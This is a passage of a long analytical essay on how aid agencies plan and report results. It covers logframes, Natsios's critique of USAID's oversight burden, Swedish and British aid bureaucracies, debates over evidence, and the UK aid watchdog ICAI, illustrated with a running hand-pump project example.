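Some defenders of the method deny that it freezes plans. In the Oxfam blog post that criticised program logic diagrams, *In praise of…. Logframes*, Teskey (2021) wrote that "No logframe is ever set in stone". Under his rules, the goal normally stays constant, while activities and outputs can change during the project. He would also drop indicators for outputs, because a project either delivers an output or does not. That would remove the figures that funders can enforce most easily, but the European Commission's checklist requires them.

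Both accounts could be right, because Teskey describes what the method allows and Bakewell and Garbutt describe how people use it. Teskey gives no figures on how often people revise logframes. The FCDO's rules require updates rather than just permitting them. Its yearly review should help, because managers no longer have to raise the need for a change unprompted. But officials could also use the review to score the project against the old logframe. In 2005 Bakewell and Garbutt noted that the British ministry's reviews routinely compared progress with the plan in the logframe. The rule does not show which kind of review is more common now.

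Many people accept that logframes become fixed but blame the people who use them. Bakewell and Garbutt came across this defence so often in interviews and in the literature that they called it a "common chorus". Gasper doubted that more training would be enough. He also thought the defence applied a double standard, because it credits the tool for whatever goes well and excuses it for whatever goes badly, so no amount of bad experience can count against it. He wanted to judge logframes by their results in actual use, just as we would call a pump badly designed if it broke whenever villagers handled it in their normal way, even if the instructions had warned them.

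Gasper was also unwilling to call the logframe basically bad. That defence has some force against the charge that logframes freeze plans, because a funder can freeze any document. If the hand-pump agency had written its plan as ten pages of prose and attached them to the contract, the manager would have faced the same approvals and embarrassment. One of Bakewell and Garbutt's respondents had dropped the matrix but kept the levels of objectives and the indicators. The links between levels became easier to get wrong, and the plan still had to include predicted results.

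The matrix itself adds precision, though, which makes departures from the plan easier to see. A prose plan might call for "safe water for about forty villages", and a manager could switch from pumps to chlorine and still meet it. The matrix specifies 40 pumps, 15 litres a minute and month 24, so even an official who has never visited the district can see that the project has changed. It also shows only one route to the outcome, so any other route looks like a deviation, even one the planners had considered and would have gladly used. Part of the problem therefore comes from the matrix, and better training would not remove it.

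### What to fix and what to leave open

Most proposals for a revisable logframe would keep the aim fixed and allow changes to the levels below it. GTZ considered a minimum plan that fixed only the strategic goals and a ceiling on inputs, and left as much of the rest as possible to joint learning during the project. Kievelitz, who reported this in 1996, suggested "target corridors" in place of exact targets. For the hand pumps, a corridor might run from 25 to 40. In 2000, the charity ActionAid adopted a planning system that included three-year plans with annual updates.

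Bakewell and Garbutt went furthest, comparing a project to a walk across a marsh, in which people agree on the first steps, test the ground and then choose the next ones. The charity would explain to its donor why it had changed direction, but would no longer have to deliver the outputs in the original plan. They admitted that they were presenting the idea for the first time and that it ran against a trend among donors towards tighter contracts.

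Funders tend to do the reverse. Gasper observed that people can sometimes agree on activities and outputs more easily than on higher aims. Where trust is low, funders enforce these lower levels most firmly, because they can check them but struggle to demonstrate impact. So they fix the number of boreholes first, although field staff learn most about the lower levels as they work.

Whether a programme that sets out to adapt can do so within a logframe therefore depends partly on which rows the funder enforces. Armstrong's four projects managed some adaptation, but one of Bakewell and Garbutt's respondents complained that the logframe approach made people plan from anticipated results when they would rather "put in effort and see what happens". Neither observation shows whether programmes that adapt do better than those that keep to their plans.

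But some changes should be difficult to make. Suppose there is no arsenic, the contractor has installed all 40 pumps, and the survey at the end of year 3 shows that 45% of households drink only pump water in the dry season, against a target of 80%. The manager says 80% was never realistic and proposes to change the target to 45%. He may be right that 80% was unrealistic, but if managers can rewrite targets after seeing the results, any project can meet its targets. Medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial before they see the data for much the same reason. Armstrong considered rigidity undesirable but saw a greater risk that agencies would spend public money without a clear idea of why, and that taxpayers would eventually lose faith in aid.

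Unlike this request, the arsenic request comes before anyone knows how the project will score, and it rests on a finding that another laboratory can check. It also keeps the aim of clean water and changes only the means.

Many real requests fall between the two. Gasper thought a target should reflect the benefits and costs of doing slightly more or less, and that people should update it as those change. The hand-pump budget allows $8,000 for each borehole and pump. Suppose the contractor installs 30 at that price and then discovers that the last ten villages need much deeper boreholes, at $20,000 each. The remaining $80,000 would pay for four more pumps, serving about 1,200 people. If chlorine for the whole period cost $5,000 a village, the agency could instead supply it to all ten villages, with about 3,000 people, for $50,000.

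The four pumps score better on the frozen output row, because 34 is closer to the target of 40 than 30 is. They also score better on the outcome row, because its indicator is the number of households that drink pump water, although its stated objective is that families drink clean water. To get credit for the chlorine, the manager must ask for a new indicator, and a funder who sees only the request form cannot easily tell an honest correction from an excuse.

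The project can deal with this by reporting both measures, with the date of the change, the reason for it and who approved it. Suppose four in five households use whichever supply reaches them, and the last ten villages stay at the original 10% for pump water. The old indicator would then show about 62%, and a new one that counted any clean water would show 80%. Readers can then compare the two figures, see how much of the apparent success comes from the new definition, and decide whether the reason for the change was good enough.

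A manager will keep such a record only if the lower figure does not automatically count as a failure. Bakewell and Garbutt wanted donors to stop penalising organisations whose activities turn out not to serve the goal, and to penalise only those that fail to learn and "carry on regardless". An evaluator following that rule would be more likely to penalise a manager who kept drilling into arsenic to reach 40 pumps than one who stopped at 20.

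## Reporting burdens and the counter-bureaucracy

A hand-pump manager might need an afternoon to write the dated record that would keep them honest about changed targets. But the manager may also have to send the funder monthly spending figures, an annual plan, procurement files and data for a standard list of indicators. Each request can be reasonable, but together they can leave no time to visit the villages.

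Andrew Natsios, who ran USAID for nearly five years until January 2006, made this complaint in *The Clash of the Counter-bureaucracy and Development* (2010), an essay for a Washington think tank. He blamed the "counter-bureaucracy", a term he took from political scientist William Gormley for government bodies whose main job is to monitor and criticise other government bodies. USAID answered to its own inspector general, the White House budget office, Congress's audit office, an office in the State Department and several congressional committees. Inside the agency, accountants, lawyers and contract officers made sure programmes followed the rules, which included 1,977 pages on procurement.

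### Natsios's argument

The essay is part memoir and part polemic, but its central argument has three premises:

1. Oversight bodies demand results that staff can count quickly, and they penalise an agency that can't supply them.
2. The programmes that are easiest to measure do the least to transform a country, and the programmes that transform it most are the hardest to measure.
3. An agency under this pressure moves money and staff time towards work that produces the figures.

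If all three are true, oversight pushes aid towards its less valuable work.

Natsios coined the term "obsessive measurement disorder" for the belief behind the first premise, that "counting everything in government programs" will produce better policy and management. This definition covers an agency that assumes more counting is always an improvement, but not one that counts vaccinated children to find the villages it missed.

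For the second premise, Natsios divided aid into three kinds of work: delivering goods and services, building local institutions, and persuading governments to change their policies. An agency controls most of what it needs to deliver bed nets, and it can count them the same day. It can't build a working health ministry without the consent of the people who run the country, and the result may take ten years to appear. In the hand-pump district, the pumps are a service and the district water office is an institution.

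The third premise is about incentives. USAID faced stiff penalties if it broke a reporting rule, but none if its officers never met local officials to discuss reform. Natsios quoted his former teacher James Q. Wilson, a scholar of public administration, who wrote that work with measurable outcomes tends to drive out work with unmeasurable ones.

The rules also affected who received the money. According to Natsios, a $1 million grant to a small charity cost USAID as much to process as a $20 million contract with a large firm. If processing either one costs $100,000, that is 10% of the grant but 0.5% of the contract. An agency short of staff will prefer the contract, even if the small charity knows the district better.

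### How heavy the load was

Ken Schofield, a former USAID mission director, told Natsios that reporting and budget work dominated almost eight months of each year in the field. One White House review of programme performance took about two months of staff time. Schofield also estimated that at least a third of USAID's American career officers had been hired for compliance work. These figures are an experienced insider's estimates rather than the results of a time study, and staff may still have visited some projects during the months dominated by reporting.

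Standard indicators added to the reporting burden. The State Department introduced them to add up results across countries, and the *Master List of Standard Indicators* (2007) runs to 22 pages. One entry is the number of newly established, full-time, trained peacekeeping staff. According to Natsios, there were 400 indicators at first and 1,100 by 2010. The OECD's *Development Co-operation Peer Reviews: United States* (2016), in which other donors assessed American aid, put USAID's standard indicators at roughly 200, down from 500. The two sets of figures are hard to reconcile, probably because they cover different lists.

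Staff reported only on the indicators that applied to their work, so a shorter list does not necessarily mean less work for a given manager. A hand-pump project that reports on six indicators still has to report on six when the State Department deletes 300 others. The OECD had also advised the United States to streamline its indicators and reporting, and in *Towards a comprehensive United States development effort* (2022) it rated that advice "partially implemented". USAID's *FY 2023 Localization Progress Report* (2024) still listed "encouraging staff to reduce reporting burdens" among the agency's current efforts.

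Extra data did not always give a better picture, either. Natsios described an argument in Afghanistan, where Pentagon officials wanted to judge the education programme by the number of school buildings finished. USAID staff wanted to count pupils, textbooks, and trained teachers who turned up for work, and to measure the share of pupils who were girls. The US military built schools quickly, but the education ministry often did not staff them. Natsios pointed out that even USAID's figures did not show whether the children were learning.

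His other main example was PEPFAR, the American HIV treatment and prevention programme that began in 2003. It counted each person who came to a clinic for antiretroviral drugs, although many never returned. USAID's field staff complained to him that they spent virtually all their time on forms and data and had none left to visit clinics or talk to local health officials.

### Testing the central premise

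The second premise depends on what "transformational" means. Natsios mostly used the word for programmes that leave behind institutions able to carry on when the funding stops. The premise is then close to true by definition, because institutions take years to build and nobody can confirm that they survive without aid until the aid has ended. But this doesn't settle whether institutions are worth more than the lives a simpler programme could save in the meantime.

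If "transformational" means that a programme greatly improved many people's lives, the premise has clear exceptions. Natsios himself cited a figure of two and a half million people on antiretroviral drugs thanks to PEPFAR. He argued that the programme was really disaster relief, since its patients need drugs for life and will lose them if Congress stops paying. That dependence is a serious weakness, but it doesn't undo the years of life patients have already gained.

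Smallpox vaccination fits Natsios's argument less well. Health workers could easily count vaccinations and cases, yet the programme also met his test that benefits should last after the work ends. The World Health Organization declared the disease eradicated in 1980, countries then stopped routine vaccination, and the benefit has continued.

Institution building can also fail. USAID helped Asian countries set up networks of advisers who visited farmers, modelled on a US service. When USAID's evaluators asked hundreds of farmers whether the advisers were useful, most said no, and the agency phased the programme out. Natsios told this story to praise the evaluators, but it also shows that an attempt to build an institution can continue for years without helping the people it is for. If USAID had exempted the programme from measurement because it was "transformational", the programme might have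 continued.

Some aid work looks unmeasurable because its effects take years to measure. In 2005 USAID commissioned a study of its support for democracy between 1985 and 2005. The researchers found that an extra $10 million in a country, in 1995 dollars, was associated with a rise of a quarter of a point on a democracy index in a given year, and that some effects appeared later. This association doesn't rule out the possibility that USAID spent more where democracy was already about to improve. But no annual report from a single project could provide this kind of evidence.

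These cases support the weaker premise that some valuable work takes longer than a budget year to show results, and that a uniform annual review will undervalue it. That premise justifies slower and more varied evaluation, but not treating difficulty of measurement as a sign of value, which would reward planners for choosing projects that nobody can check.

Oversight's effect on how the money was allocated is less certain. Health grew from about 6% of the American aid budget in 1995 to nearly 30% in 2008. In 2009, governance and the rule of law received 8%, or 4% excluding Iraq and Afghanistan. Natsios suspected that measurability was one reason health programmes grew. He also noted that no lobby opposes fighting disease, while American farm groups oppose agricultural aid and foreign elites resist political reform. The AIDS epidemic was another obvious reason to spend more on health.

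Scholarships fit Natsios's account better. USAID awarded 17,000 to 18,000 of them in the 1980s and fewer than 1,000 a year by 2010, though its staff considered them its most successful programme. Natsios blamed the decline on demands for controls and quick outcomes. The end of the Cold War may also have contributed, because it removed a political reason to train foreign officials in America.

### What he proposed

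Natsios wanted to keep quantitative indicators for much of service delivery, but to assess institution building and policy reform through field evaluations in several countries, in which specialists interview the people a programme is meant to help. USAID had run an office for such evaluations, but his successor abolished it while setting up the new indicator system. Natsios wanted to exempt think tanks, scholarships and conflict prevention, among other things, from short-term quantitative measurement.

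He also wanted officials to stop treating fast spending as a sign of success. The White House held a monthly meeting on how quickly agencies were spending aid money in Iraq and Afghanistan. The easiest way to spend faster was to hire a large contractor and leave out the Afghan officials, whose debates would cause delays.

Natsios's most unusual proposal was that the officer who designed a project should stay in the country and manage it to the end. An impact evaluation would then count towards that officer's promotion and pay, and would have to allow for events outside the officer's control. This would replace many small reports with one judgment, but it would tie an officer's career to that judgment. It would also favour projects that end when a posting does, although Natsios himself had complained about short time horizons.

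### The case for controls

Natsios called financial audits, fraud investigations and checks on accounting systems essential, and agreed that countries with weak institutions are risky places to spend public money. He objected mainly to auditors who also judged whether a programme was good development.

Some readers thought he had let USAID off too lightly. Cate Rogers, an Australian aid official, reviewed the essay in Devpolicy's *USAID* (2010), and a reader commented that administrators always consider themselves the best people to regulate administrators, and that "the track record of in-house oversight isn't all that great either". Rogers agreed, and said the failures of USAID's own targets and measurement had helped the counter-bureaucracy gain influence.

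Controls can also be worth more than the fraud they uncover. Suppose a hand-pump contractor is tempted to bill for 40 boreholes but drill only 30, a theft of $80,000. If the prospect of an inspection cuts the chance of this fraud from 20% to 5%, it saves an average of $12,000 per project, even in years when the inspector finds nothing wrong. Inspections may also protect other projects, because taxpayers who read about boreholes that were never drilled may stop supporting aid.

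This is a good argument for receipts and surprise visits but a weaker one for long lists of indicators, since counting trained peacekeepers won't identify who stole the money for their training. Neither side had good figures on whether compliance work did more good than harm. Natsios had found no research on how it affected American aid, and he offered no estimate of how much fraud it had prevented.

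### What Swedish aid staff did with results demands

In *Obsessive Measurement Disorder or Pragmatic Bureaucracy?*, Alexius and Vähämäki (2024) applied Natsios's concept to Swedish aid. They analysed hundreds of documents and about 80 interviews, mostly from 2017 to 2023. The seven organisations they studied in detail included charities, a trade union body, public agencies, a university programme and the carmaker Volvo. They expected to find more of the disorder where there were more rules, where money had passed through more organisations, and where consultants had sold more measurement methods.

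They found no clear pattern for the number of rules and mixed evidence on the length of the chain. Some consultants increased the burden, while others told clients they could leave parts of a matrix blank. Some staff also valued reporting. A doctoral student who at first resented a monthly report came to like it because it gave him a deadline and an audience.

Many staff complied with unwelcome demands only on paper. In a chemicals project run with the United Nations' food agency, evaluators complained that the reported achievements did not match the logframe. Staff revised the targets, and one of them admitted that the work had not really changed. The authors also retell an anecdote about an inspector from a Swedish sexual health charity who visited an African partner. She found a poster that read "Abstinence!", apparently meant for a church that also funded the group. When she came back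 from the ladies' room, a poster about condoms had replaced the first one.

Others did not comply. When Sida introduced a compulsory calculation of results in 1971, only about 10% of its staff carried it out as intended. A review in 2000 found that four of Sida's nearly 5,000 projects had met a requirement to rate progress against the logframe. An agency's staff can therefore spend much less time on such tasks than its official rules imply.

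Alexius and Vähämäki called the usual response "pragmatic bureaucracy", in which staff follow the rules when they help and bend them when they don't. They found less obsessive measurement than they had expected. They also concluded that the disorder is an individual's experience of too much regulation, not a condition an outsider can verify.

That diagnosis is milder partly because it addresses a different question. Natsios claimed that oversight had altered what USAID paid for, which could be true even if every employee felt calm about the paperwork. Interviews about funded projects can't show which projects an agency turned down because their results would be hard to count. The interviewees also had reason to describe themselves as sensible, and they tended to say that overregulation happened elsewhere or in the past. The authors do not claim that their sample represents aid as a whole.

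Paper compliance also has a drawback, which calling it "pragmatic" can obscure. If staff revise targets to please an evaluator, or change a poster before an inspection, the project may be better off, but the funder learns less from the report. The controls then take up time without providing the assurance meant to justify them.

The book corrects Natsios on where the demands come from. In one case, Sida's head had said that partners need not use a particular results matrix, and the agency had changed its guidelines to match, but one of its officers still demanded a matrix from Union to Union, the trade union body, with about three weeks' notice. Union to Union could produce one fairly easily because it already required logframes from every group that applied to it for funding. Both organisations wanted fewer controls on the money they received and more on the money they gave out. So if a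 legislature cut its demands, the last organisation in the chain might not face fewer.

### The end of USAID

Agencies also report results to protect themselves. In the mid-1990s USAID faced a new law that required measurable goals and a proposal to merge the agency into the State Department. According to Natsios, Brian Atwood, who then led USAID, embraced the law to prove to the agency's enemies that aid worked. In Natsios's view, USAID went further than most agencies because it was politically weaker. Dan Honig, a scholar of public management, has since tested whether such insecurity leads to tighter control. Researchers at George Mason University later ranked USAID first of 24 federal agencies for the quality of its performance reporting. USAID remained independent, but Natsios credited Hillary Clinton, then First Lady, with saving it, and critics kept saying that the agency could not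 show results.

USAID continued to receive praise and publicise it. Devex's *USAID Lauds OECD Report, Highlights Success in PPP and M&E* describes how the agency publicised a favourable review of its monitoring while trying to persuade Congress not to cut aid. Results for America's *2020 Invest in What Works Federal Standard of Excellence* (2020), from a group that promotes the use of evidence in government, called USAID a leader in "evidence-based investing". According to USAID's *Agency Financial Report* (2024), the agency's next performance report was due at the White House budget office in January 2025.

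On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign development aid. On 10 February USAID's inspector general, Paul Martin, warned that the pause and staff cuts had weakened checks on $8.2 billion of unspent humanitarian money, and the White House dismissed him the next day. In March Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, announced that the government was cancelling 83% of USAID's programmes. On 1 July the agency stopped running foreign aid, and the State Department took over the remaining programmes. Rubio wrote that USAID had little to show for its work since the end of the Cold War.

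So a strong record of reporting was not enough to save the agency. One case can't show that the record was worthless. It may have helped USAID survive earlier attacks, and nobody knows what would have happened with worse reports. The dismissal of the inspector general also makes it hard to attribute the closure to the counter-bureaucracy, which was losing power at the same time.

Individual programmes may gain more protection from visible results. In 2005 Natsios offered to make a new $1.2 billion malaria programme centralised and measurable, like PEPFAR, if the White House placed it in USAID, and the White House agreed. In July 2025 Congress cancelled billions of dollars in foreign aid, but senators first removed a proposed $400 million cut to PEPFAR. However, the pause had already disrupted clinics that PEPFAR paid for. The programme had also long had supporters in both parties, so its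 figures may not be why the senators spared it.

Results also protect an agency only if the politicians who oversee it want those results. When Rubio announced the cancellations in March, he said the programmes had not served America's core national interests, and an agency cannot answer that objection with a count of children treated for malaria. *Answering the Call*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposed new metrics to fit his priorities, grouped by whether aid makes the United States "Safer", "Stronger" or "More Prosperous".

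## Who decides what counts as a result

The metrics that CSIS proposed for American aid would change which programmes look successful without changing what happens in clinics or villages. Critics of the results agenda, the push to plan, fund and justify aid by measured results, think results tools in general have this effect. They argue that whoever sets the indicator decides what the project is for.

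Suppose the hand-pump agency has money for one more borehole. It could drill beside a market, where 50 households each spend ten minutes a day fetching water, or in a hamlet where 15 households each spend two hours. If the indicator is the number of households that drink pump water, the market is the better site, by 50 to 15. If the indicator is time saved, the hamlet is better, because a pump right by their homes would save its households a total of 30 hours a day, compared with about eight at the market. Both figures would be accurate, so choosing between the indicators means judging whose needs matter more. An official in the capital can make that judgment just by entering an indicator in the logframe.

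Somebody has to make that judgment with or without a logframe. A manager with no indicator might drill by the market because the chief lives there, and a written indicator at least lets people in the hamlet see the choice and object to it. The critics therefore have to show that the tools tend to give the choice to people far from the project, and that staff and villagers then find it hard to contest. Showing that indicators contain values is not enough.

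### Eyben's artefacts

Rosalind Eyben, an anthropologist who once advised the British aid ministry, calls these tools "artefacts". In the *Introduction* to *The Politics of Evidence and Results in International Development* (2015), she and Guijt use the word for the processes, mechanisms and tools with which organisations assess results and produce evidence. Examples include logframes, results reports and value-for-money tests (which compare what a programme achieves with what it costs).

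Some artefacts work through authority, as when a funder refuses to pay until a charity accepts a target, and others work through habit. The official who set the target of 40 pumps never meets the family that can't afford the fee. The manager passes the target on to the contractor and so helps enforce it. Field staff spend so long on reporting that they have no time to ask whether 40 was the right number, and a table of baselines and percentages looks too scientific to argue with. After a year or two, people who set out to help villagers run their own water supply may describe their job as delivering pumps.

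Eyben and Guijt also report that aid workers censor themselves. A senior United Nations official told them that his agency had argued for months with a government funder whose own staff knew their demands were ridiculous, but "in the end it comes down to money". Other aid workers complained over coffee or beer but not in public, because they feared hostile newspapers or losing their jobs.

*Cultures of Evaluation*, a paper by an evaluator who had worked inside large aid charities, describes a programme whose count of people reached grew from hundreds to a few million because a local partner had misread the counting rules. The number passed several checks and went into the annual report. Aid workers call such figures "sausage numbers" because nobody is sure what is in them. The evaluator and a colleague also looked into what had happened to one charity's evaluations of its emergency work,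 and found that managers had shelved or buried a significant number of them.

Confidentiality terms kept the evaluator from naming the charities, so outsiders can't check these stories. A charity that depends on donations would also have reason to hide bad news even without logframes. The sausage numbers are more clearly a product of the results agenda, because the charity started counting people reached only when its managers wanted a total to publish, and the staff who had to produce it objected.

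### Four ministers and three meanings of "result"

Britain's Department for International Development (DFID) is the best-documented case of leaders changing what counts as a result. Valters and Whitty (2017) interviewed more than 60 people, including former ministers and senior officials, for their study *The politics of the results agenda in DFID*, written for the London think tank ODI.

Clare Short, who ran DFID from its creation in 1997 until 2003, measured success by whether poor countries were moving towards international targets for reducing poverty. DFID did not claim a share of that progress for Britain, and it gave much of its money directly to governments. The Treasury insisted on a results system, so she built one around the international targets, and individual projects got less attention. One economist recalled an internal review which found that many logframes contained no numbers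 except page numbers.

Valters and Whitty date the start of the results agenda to 2007, under Labour, though it is usually associated with the Conservatives. The government had promised to raise aid to 0.7% of national income, and after the crash of 2008 it had to defend a growing aid budget to voters who were getting poorer. Douglas Alexander, the minister, argued that a wasted pound was a loss both to the taxpayer and to a child who didn't get a teacher.

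In 2009 officials added baselines and yearly milestones to the logframe and changed how projects were reviewed each year. Reviewers had previously judged whether a project was likely to reach its outcome. Now they checked whether it had delivered what its designers had promised for that year. A hand-pump project with a late drilling rig but keen, well-trained villagers could score well under the old criterion but would fail its first review under the new one.

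Andrew Mitchell, the Conservative who took over DFID in 2010, went further. He had decided that a centre-right aid policy would be the results agenda. In the Bilateral Aid Review of 2011, DFID's country offices had to bid for their budgets by offering results that Britain could claim as its own. Mitchell called this an internal market. If the Rwandan office could get a girl into school for £40 a year, the Ethiopian office would have to explain why it needed £60. At those prices, £1.2 million would buy 30,000 school places in Rwanda and 20,000 in Ethiopia, which is a useful comparison, though neither number measures whether the girls learn to read.

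Officials told Valters and Whitty that they had very little time to prepare for the bidding, and that offices promised too much because everyone wanted a bigger budget. Alan Winters, then the chief economist, recalled that colleagues who worked on governance and social policy felt "squeezed out as they couldn't produce hard numbers". Natsios said something similar about USAID. The officials' accounts come from interviews, though, and the study does not measure how much money moved away from governance and social policy work.

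Brendan Whitty had helped run a network that campaigned on this subject, which may have influenced the study's emphasis. But he and Valters also spoke to the ministers who had pushed the changes through, and they concluded that the agenda was politically understandable and had made DFID more focused on what it could achieve. They found that statisticians and economists had gained power from it, as ministers had. One official described a minister's priority as "a hook for people to gain power within an organisation".

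Justine Greening, an accountant, replaced Mitchell in 2012. She lowered the threshold at which a programme needed a minister's personal approval from £40 million to £5 million, so she had many more decisions to make. But she also backed an internal review that led to the "Smart Rules" in 2014. These replaced more than 200 compliance tasks with 37 rules and were meant to let staff adapt their programmes. Greening's instincts differed from her officials'. Charities working for DFID told the researchers that they had not yet felt much benefit from the new rules.

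### The Big Push Forward

The network that Whitty helped to run began in September 2010, when more than 70 people met in Britain to discuss the results agenda. According to *The Big Push Forward*, a page from the Institute of Development Studies, which hosted the network, they first called themselves the Big Pushback, against "a narrowing of what is valued and how value is measured". They adopted the more hopeful name Big Push Forward in 2011, held a conference on the politics of evidence in April 2013, and in 2015 published the book that Eyben and Guijt introduce.

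Before the conference, the network surveyed aid practitioners. People working in monitoring and evaluation reported better experiences of the results agenda than programme officers did, and senior staff were more positive than technical advisers or middle managers. Academics and consultants were the most negative. Eyben and Guijt point out that the organisers belonged to this group, and admit that not everyone shared their initial views.

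The pattern fits the claim about power, since the people who gain authority from the tools like them best. It also fits a more ordinary explanation, that evaluators understand the tools and know which parts to ignore. The survey can't show how common either view is, because in January 2013 the network was trying to "crowd-source" accounts of how the results agenda felt in practice, and people with a grievance are more likely to answer an open appeal.

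DFID ran its own survey that July, and according to its summary, 446 of the 552 staff invited (81%) responded. Of these, 87% agreed that evidence was important for their work, and nearly half thought that spending more time on evidence had helped the department reduce poverty. This is a much better sample, but the staff were answering their employer. Staff who value evidence may also still resent targets, such as one for pumps.

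The conference collected cases rather than counts, with participants bringing examples of artefacts from their own organisations. They discussed these under a rule that nobody would reveal who had said what. Even so, some would not present their cases, and others kept theirs out of the book. Eyben and Guijt treat this silence as a sign of power at work. They may well be right, but their theory becomes hard to disprove if silence counts as evidence for it.

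The network had no money for travel, so nearly everyone who came to the conference worked for an aid agency or a project it funded, or was a consultant or researcher. Organisations in the countries that receive aid have the least say, and they were largely absent from a discussion about whose view counts. One exception was a Palestinian organisation of disabled people, whose representative spoke by video link from Ramallah. Duncan Green, an Oxfam adviser who reviewed the book, called the talk the highlight of the event. The organisation had met so many donor demands that it "became a stranger in our own project".

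The book is less hostile to the results agenda than the network had been at the start. It describes staff who quietly revised or ignored reporting rules to protect other work, and some who put the tools to good use. Chris Roche, an Australian researcher and one of the editors, describes people who used the fashion for value for money, or for theories of change, to raise questions about inequality that their managers would otherwise have avoided. Others arranged for front-line staff to speak directly to the people who set priorities. *Towards an Alternative Development Management Paradigm?* (Shutt, 2016), a review for Sweden's aid analysis group by another former member of the network, also calls the experience mixed. Shutt found that numerical targets in Britain had improved reporting but had also brought more control and less attention to learning.

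So the artefacts don't fully dictate what staff do. How much freedom staff have seems to depend on their seniority and nerve, and on whether their organisation needs the next grant.

### The argument of January 2013

Three months before the conference, Eyben and Roche debated the matter on Green's blog with Chris Whitty (not Brendan Whitty), DFID's chief scientific adviser, and Stefan Dercon, its chief economist.

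Eyben and Roche (2013), in *The political implications of evidence-based approaches*, objected to a narrow idea of evidence as proof of "what works", preferably from experiments. They argued that this idea, which came from medicine, suits the treatment of individuals better than communities, where people may not agree on what the problem is. Whitty and Dercon (2013), in *The evidence debate continues*, also drew on medicine. Whitty recalled senior doctors telling him that every patient was different. Those doctors lost the argument, and over ten years the chance of dying from a heart attack fell by 40%. He and Dercon added that researchers had spent 30 years developing ways to run trials on whole communities.

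Whitty and Dercon had contrasted cattle plague and bridges, where people had tested solutions for decades, with police corruption and violence against women, where they had not. Eyben and Roche replied, in *Evidence and results wonkwar final salvo (for now)*, that the two pairs are different kinds of problem, and that testing had gone further with the first because those problems stay the same. Corruption involves many people who disagree about what is wrong and who change their behaviour as others act, so a solution from one place may not work in another. Eyben and Roche also said the field had more evidence than the officials claimed. Anthropologists and sociologists had studied it at length, but economists had not been reading their work.

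The second dispute was about politics. Eyben and Roche said that technical language builds an "anti-politics firewall" around aid. If a project treats poor people as subjects who need a remedy, nobody has to ask why they are poor or who benefits from it. Whitty and Dercon called the choice between politics and evidence a false one, because anyone who wants to change the balance of power also needs to know what works. They cited studies that found surprisingly good effects when Indian villages reserved leadership posts for women. Experts had also expected schemes that let communities run their own projects to succeed, but the results of trials were disappointing. Without such tests, they argued, agencies keep doing useless things to the people least able to bear them.

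Finally, Eyben and Roche asked why DFID, if it believed in evidence, had not studied how its own results and value-for-money rules affected its staff and partners. The British police had brought in ethnographers to study police behaviour, they said, and DFID could do the same. Whitty and Dercon chose not to write again, so this point got no answer.

The two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Eyben and Roche listed the common ground: context and politics matter, power is generally biased against the poor, research should mix its methods, patronising experts are a nuisance, little is known about how far aid agencies can transform a society, and everyone is often wrong. Green (2013), in *So What do I take Away from The Great Evidence Debate*, thought the sides had mostly talked past each other. After about 500 votes, his readers favoured Whitty and Dercon by 34% to 31%, a margin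 of about 15 people.

The two sides talked past each other partly because they used "evidence" to mean two things. The Africa Evidence Network's *The politics of evidence* (2020), which summarises the April conference, separates evidence about what works from evidence about how well a programme is performing. A trial comparing villages with and without pumps provides the first kind, while a return recording that 34 of 40 pumps are in place provides the second. Whitty and Dercon made a strong case for trials, and it is hard to see how aid recipients would gain from fewer of them. But heart-attack research doesn't justify a system in which country offices bid for money by promising numerical results. Eyben and Roche had added to the confusion by opening with an attack on experiments, when most of their network's complaints were about targets and reports.

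### What the watchdog found

Mitchell had also set up the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), a watchdog that reports to Parliament, and in 2015 it reviewed his agenda. ICAI's *DFID’s approach to delivering impact* drew on 44 earlier reports and 67 field visits, with closer studies of Ethiopia, Pakistan and Rwanda. Its reviewers interviewed more than 400 people the aid was meant to help, a group the Big Push Forward had hardly reached.

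ICAI credited the results agenda with improving accountability and discipline in measurement, but found that some of DFID's tools had drawn attention to the quantity of results over their quality. The department's global totals showed the scale of its activity but little about how people's lives had changed. Programmes ran for three years on average, too short for most lasting change, and annual reviews did more to check on contractors than to learn from them.

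This largely supports the critics, and it comes from a body with no stake in their campaign. But the review did not find that British aid was failing, and 63% of ICAI's reports had given programmes one of the top two ratings for impact on a four-point scale. The review also did not compare its findings with the years before 2007, when DFID measured less and might have had the same weaknesses unrecorded.

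ICAI asked for a results framework that would also capture stronger institutions and better policies. DFID (2015) accepted this only in part, saying it had already invested heavily in its framework. DFID's next departmental plan relied less on totals. According to Valters and Whitty, six of its 14 commitments were based on specific output indicators. ICAI (2018) still listed results management as an outstanding issue from its 2015 review.

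### Smaller budgets and fewer people to check

In 2020 the government merged DFID into the Foreign Office to form the FCDO. The FCDO has much less money for programmes, because British aid is due to fall from 0.5% of national income to 0.3% by 2027. In late 2025, Devex's *Watchdog warns UK aid risks ‘strategic drift’ away from the neediest* reported ICAI's concern that cuts and policy changes were pulling aid away from reducing poverty.

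The watchdog then faced the value-for-money test that it had criticised. In January 2026 Jenny Chapman, the development minister, told MPs that she was considering its future. *Why maintaining the role of the Independent Commission for Aid Impact…* (2026), from Bond, the network of British aid charities, quotes her as asking "whether that is the right use of money". Supporters defended ICAI on the same terms. The Center for Global Development's *How is the UK Aid Watchdog Viewed within FCDO?* found that one in seven of the ministry's published business cases referred to ICAI's reviews, although a reference doesn't prove that a review changed anyone's mind.

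ICAI's *Government confirms continuing role for aid watchdog* (2026) announced in March that ICAI would survive. Its budget fell by 40% from 1 April. Chapman (2026), in *Correspondence from the Minister of State for International Development & Africa*, called this proportionate to the cut in aid, which is also 40%, from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income. But a review of a £50 million programme needs much the same travel and interviews as a review of one twice the size, so the cost of checking aid doesn't fall in proportion to the amount spent. The International Development Committee's *Correspondence to the Foreign Secretary and the Duchy of Lancaster* (2026) warned that waste and misuse could go unnoticed.

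Ministers are meanwhile moving away from grant-funded projects towards investment and partnerships, which may not produce things that can be counted, such as pumps. This removes some of the old pressure to produce totals but leaves open what now counts as a result. In June ICAI (2026) added how the government measures impact to its list of subjects for review. In November ICAI concluded that Britain should say publicly how it will judge whether its partnerships succeed, and that partner countries wanted clearer ways to influence the priorities.

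## Steering by field judgment or by targets

Aid staff have complained about targets for decades, but few people enjoy supervision even when it improves their work, so these complaints can't show whether projects would go better without targets. The scholar Dan Honig used project records from nine aid agencies to study when agencies do better with "navigation by judgment", his term for letting field staff steer a project by what they see instead of by targets set from above.

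### What control prevents

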